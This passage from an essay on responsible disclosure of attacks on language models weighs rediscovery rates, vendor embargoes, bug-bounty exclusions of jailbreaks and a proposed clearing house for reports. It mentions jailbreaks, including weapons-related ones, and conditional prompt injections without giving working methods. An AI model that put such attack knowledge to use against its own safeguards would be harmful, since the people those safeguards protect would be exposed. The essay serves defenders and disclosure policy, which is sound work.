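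Rando's distinction is a problem for the inevitable-rediscovery argument, because the premises about rediscovery and the premise about defenses tend to be true of different papers. Small variations on known jailbreaks are the attacks others are most likely to find, but publishing them teaches defenders the least. Defenders learn far more from an attack that reveals a new weakness, but there is less reason to expect that others will find it.

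### Benefits that would also have come anyway

If someone else is about to find an attack, the benefits of publishing it may also soon come from someone else. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that defenders may also discover things for themselves. In that case, publication brings the harm and the benefit forward by the same amount of time, so anyone who dismisses the harm because it would have happened anyway can't count the benefit in full.

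Invented numbers make the symmetry easier to see. Consider a two-year period, and suppose that once an attack is public, defenders gain 10 units a month and misusers do 6 units of damage a month. Suppose also that whoever finds the attack next would publish it.

| | Average wait of 131 days | 5.7% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Time by which publishing brings everything forward | 4 months | 23 months |
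| Benefit | 40 | 230 |
| Harm | 24 | 138 |
| Net benefit | 16 | 92 |

A team that ignored the harm and counted two full years of benefit would value publication at 240 in both columns. If the damage were 14 units a month, the net results would be −16 and −92. Rapid rediscovery makes the decision matter less, but it can't make a harmful publication useful, because the monthly benefit and the monthly damage are multiplied by the same number of months.

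The best reply is that the next finder may not publish. A criminal who finds the attack will use it quietly, and defenders will learn nothing. If criminals would find it in four months and defenders would otherwise stay ignorant for the full two years, publishing brings 240 units of benefit and 24 of harm. The team's one-sided accounting is then nearly right. (The harm is somewhat higher in practice, since a method that everybody has does more damage than one criminal's secret.)

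But this reply is a reason to tell defenders, not necessarily everyone. If the vendor is the only defender who can act, a private report secures most of the 240 units without revealing the attack to anyone else. The benefit of publishing outweighs the harm only when a private report can't reach some of the defenders, or when a vendor won't act on one.

### Telling the vendor first

When a fix is possible, rapid rediscovery is first of all a reason to hurry the private report. Let F be the time that the vendor needs to fix the flaw. If the team publishes at once, misusers have the attack for all of F. If the team tells only the vendor, misusers have it only from the moment one of them finds it, which on average leaves them

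F − (1 − exp(−hF)) / h

The table makes the pessimistic assumption that every second finder would misuse the attack or spread it.

| Time to fix | Publish at once | Private report, average wait 131 days | Private report, 5.7% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 30 days | 3 days | 2 hours |
| 60 days | 60 days | 12 days | 7 hours |
| 90 days | 90 days | 25 days | 16 hours |

Even at the faster rate, a private report removes most of the danger period. Short embargoes make sense when rediscovery is this fast. In the same column, a deadline that gets the vendor to finish in 30 days instead of 90 shortens the danger period by 22 days. At a rediscovery rate of 5.7% a year, it shortens the period by about 14 hours, which would hardly justify rushing a repair. Anthropic's 30-day deadline for the most serious software flaws follows the same logic.

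A publication deadline helps only if the vendor can meet it. If the team publishes after 30 days and the fix takes 90, attackers can use the published method for the last 60 days, however likely rediscovery is.

Publishing an attack immediately becomes attractive when misusers are likely to rediscover it long before it can be fixed. If they take a week on average and a fix takes 90 days, they will have the attack for about 83 of those days even if its discoverers keep it secret. Users might be better off knowing about the danger from the start. Even then, the discoverers could begin with a warning that leaves out the method.

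### When nobody can fix the flaw

If the flaw is never repaired, an embargo only postpones the decision. The team still has to weigh the head start that publication would give attackers against what other people could do with the knowledge.

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that people discussing AI research borrowed their conclusions from software security, where publishing a flaw often favors the defense. They see no reason to assume the same is true of AI, partly because an adequate defense may not exist. But they were writing about AI research in general, including work with no vendor to notify. An attack on a chatbot is closer to a software flaw, since one company can change the product for all its users.

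That company may still have no simple fix. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, explain that fixing a model may mean retraining, redesigning or repurposing it. It can also be hard to show that a model has a flaw, because everyone expects it to make some mistakes. A spam filter that misses one message isn't broken, but an easy way to get any message past it is worth reporting. Outsiders also can't tell which version of a commercial model they are using, and may be unable to reproduce a problem after the company changes the model.

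Vendors sometimes cite this difficulty as a reason to refuse reports altogether. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote Google's explanation that such problems need long-term work across several disciplines. They dispute it because some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Blocking known examples can give the developer more time to address the underlying weakness, though it doesn't remove it.

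Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives developers advance notice of security vulnerabilities. A problem counts as a vulnerability only if it is reproducible, malicious people could soon exploit it, and a technical fix is feasible. Universal jailbreaks can qualify. Transluce puts most problems with a model's behavior in a separate category because it also wants to remain free to publish its findings and hold developers to account.

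When an attack has no fix, a team can ask who could use the details. Prompt injection was worth publishing without a fix because developers who understood it could keep a model away from private files or stop it from sending messages. But publishing a jailbreak prompt that gets a model to help with a biological weapon wouldn't help potential victims protect themselves, and a regulator needs to know only that the safeguards fail. Disclosing that failure gives attackers a hint, but much less help than a working method would.

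The developer of an open-weight model can't repair copies that people have already downloaded, but a private report may still improve the next release. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) recommends at least trying to alert the model's maker or the platform that hosts it. A public warning can also reach companies that have built products on the model and could switch to another.

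### What researchers do in practice

Published papers rarely show whether their authors considered any of this. Lent and colleagues reviewed 80 peer-reviewed papers on the security of language technology from 2019 to 2024. None stated that its authors had told a vendor before publishing, and 41 didn't discuss ethics at all. Only 37% mentioned the possibility of misuse.

These figures probably make the researchers look more careless than they were. Many of the papers attacked models the researchers had trained themselves, or old public ones such as Google's BERT, so there was often no urgent report to make. Some teams may also have told a vendor without writing it down. The sample left out preprints, including the one by Zou and colleagues, who did notify the companies. But even the papers on newer commercial models, such as OpenAI's, didn't make clear whether anyone had contacted the vendor.

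The review also found that 36% of the papers provided no usable code. Lent and colleagues criticize this because attackers will find time to rebuild a method, while busy defenders may not. They advise researchers to contact vendors 60 to 90 days before publication and to release code where appropriate, or explain in the paper why they did not. A team that thinks its code is too dangerous to release should consider whether to publish the attack at all.

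Security researchers are more used to reporting flaws, but they seldom explain how they weighed the consequences. Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Computer Security Research*, reviewed all 1,154 papers from the four leading security conferences of 2024. Where papers discussed ethics, they concentrated on matters such as responsible disclosure and ethics board approval. They included little about balancing harms and benefits, which is harder than reporting that the vendor was told because it requires estimating the harm publication will do.

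Recent preprints differ in how long they wait before publishing. The *GitInject* team told GitHub, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google about its attacks and released them after the agreed period had passed. It sent no new notice about two attacks from a class that others had already reported publicly. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026), a study of prompt injections that take effect only under certain conditions, appeared while its researchers were still notifying the affected vendors. They offered their attack generator only to vetted researchers on request, which limits misuse of the tool but doesn't restore the time vendors would have had to prepare before the idea became public.

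### What happens to private reports

A private report protects people only if somebody reads it. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. It found no reporting channel at 36% of them, and only 18% mentioned AI-specific problems. Among model developers, only 8% lacked a channel and 48% mentioned such problems.

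Whether a company wants to hear about an attack depends heavily on the kind.

| Attack | Policies that accept reports | Policies that exclude them |
|---|---|---|
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |

Piao and colleagues suggest that companies accept reports of model extraction because their own intellectual property is at stake. A jailbreak mostly endangers other people. Google's policy excluded jailbreaks partly on the grounds that they affect only the user's own session. That is true of their effect on the software, but somebody could use the answer to build a weapon that harms others. OpenAI said it excluded them because problems with a model's behavior "cannot be fixed directly". OpenAI and several other companies did offer a separate, unpaid way to report problems that their bounty programs excluded.

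Those policies date from August 2025 or earlier. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that a year later, OpenAI and Anthropic were still the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. They tried Google's suggested alternative, the feedback buttons in its chatbot, but found no way to describe a method and got no confirmation that anyone had received the report.

The bounty programs for weapons-related jailbreaks have non-disclosure agreements with no end date. Anthropic's requires participants to get its consent before revealing even jailbreaks it has already fixed, and OpenAI's covers every prompt, answer and finding. It is also unclear whether a signer may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness. A permanent embargo gives a vendor no deadline and prevents other developers from learning what to avoid. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that many people post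 their jailbreaks on X instead. Gleave's organization tests models for several developers and governments, so both authors know these programs well but also have a stake in how companies treat outside testers.

Reporting an attack privately can take time. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes how its researchers emailed Anthropic's user-safety address in April 2026 and again on May 20, but got no meaningful feedback. They then wrote to individual safety researchers whose addresses they found on Anthropic's papers, and one promised to pass the details on. OpenAI's support staff forwarded the findings to the teams responsible.

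The two emails to Anthropic were 20 to 49 days apart. If the average wait for a second finder is 131 days, the chance of rediscovery in that time is 14 to 31%. A slow response to a report can therefore use up a good part of the time that secrecy is supposed to provide before someone else finds the attack.

Legal risk discourages some people from reporting attacks. Looking for harmful answers can break a company's terms of use, and researchers can't be sure that promises not to sue cover jailbreaks. New laws may not reduce this risk. In *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), the Disclose.io project, which campaigns for protections for security researchers, found that ten US state bills on advanced AI regulate developers rather than researchers, and that none includes a safe harbor for security research done with the help of AI.

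### A shared place to report attacks

Several groups have proposed an organization that would pass reports on to every affected company. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, observed that many researchers don't report the flaws they find, or tell only one developer when several have the same problem. They called for a Disclosure Coordination Center to distribute reports in a standard format. Cattell and colleagues had earlier proposed an independent panel to settle disputes over whether a model's behavior counts as a flaw, given the developer's stated purpose for the model.

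Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe a clearing house for jailbreaks that would combine these roles. It would accept reports all year, grade them by a public standard, and tell all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time. After a limited embargo, it would help the finder publish and collect a reward. It would also publish figures on how many jailbreaks it receives and how long developers take to fix them. Until it exists, they want companies to narrow their non-disclosure agreements so that finders can warn governments and other affected developers before a jailbreak is fixed, and describe their work in general terms afterward.

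Part of this system already exists. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and four other universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports into CERT/CC's long-running process for software flaws. The tool is at an early stage and works only if AI companies respond.

A clearing house would also see something that no single vendor can, which is whether two people have reported the same attack to different companies. That would be valuable during an embargo. Suppose the organization starts out thinking it equally likely that an attack has an average wait of 30 days or of five years. If a second, independent report arrives within 30 days, the chance that the attack is the easy kind rises to

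0.632 / (0.632 + 0.016) ≈ 97%

where 0.632 and 0.016 are the chances of a second report within 30 days in the two cases. If no report arrives, the chance falls to 27%. The organization could shorten the embargo in the first case and give the vendor more time in the second, instead of choosing one deadline for every attack. It would have to make sure that the second finder hadn't heard about the first report, and it would need very good security of its own, because it would hold a collection of working attacks that nobody had yet fixed.
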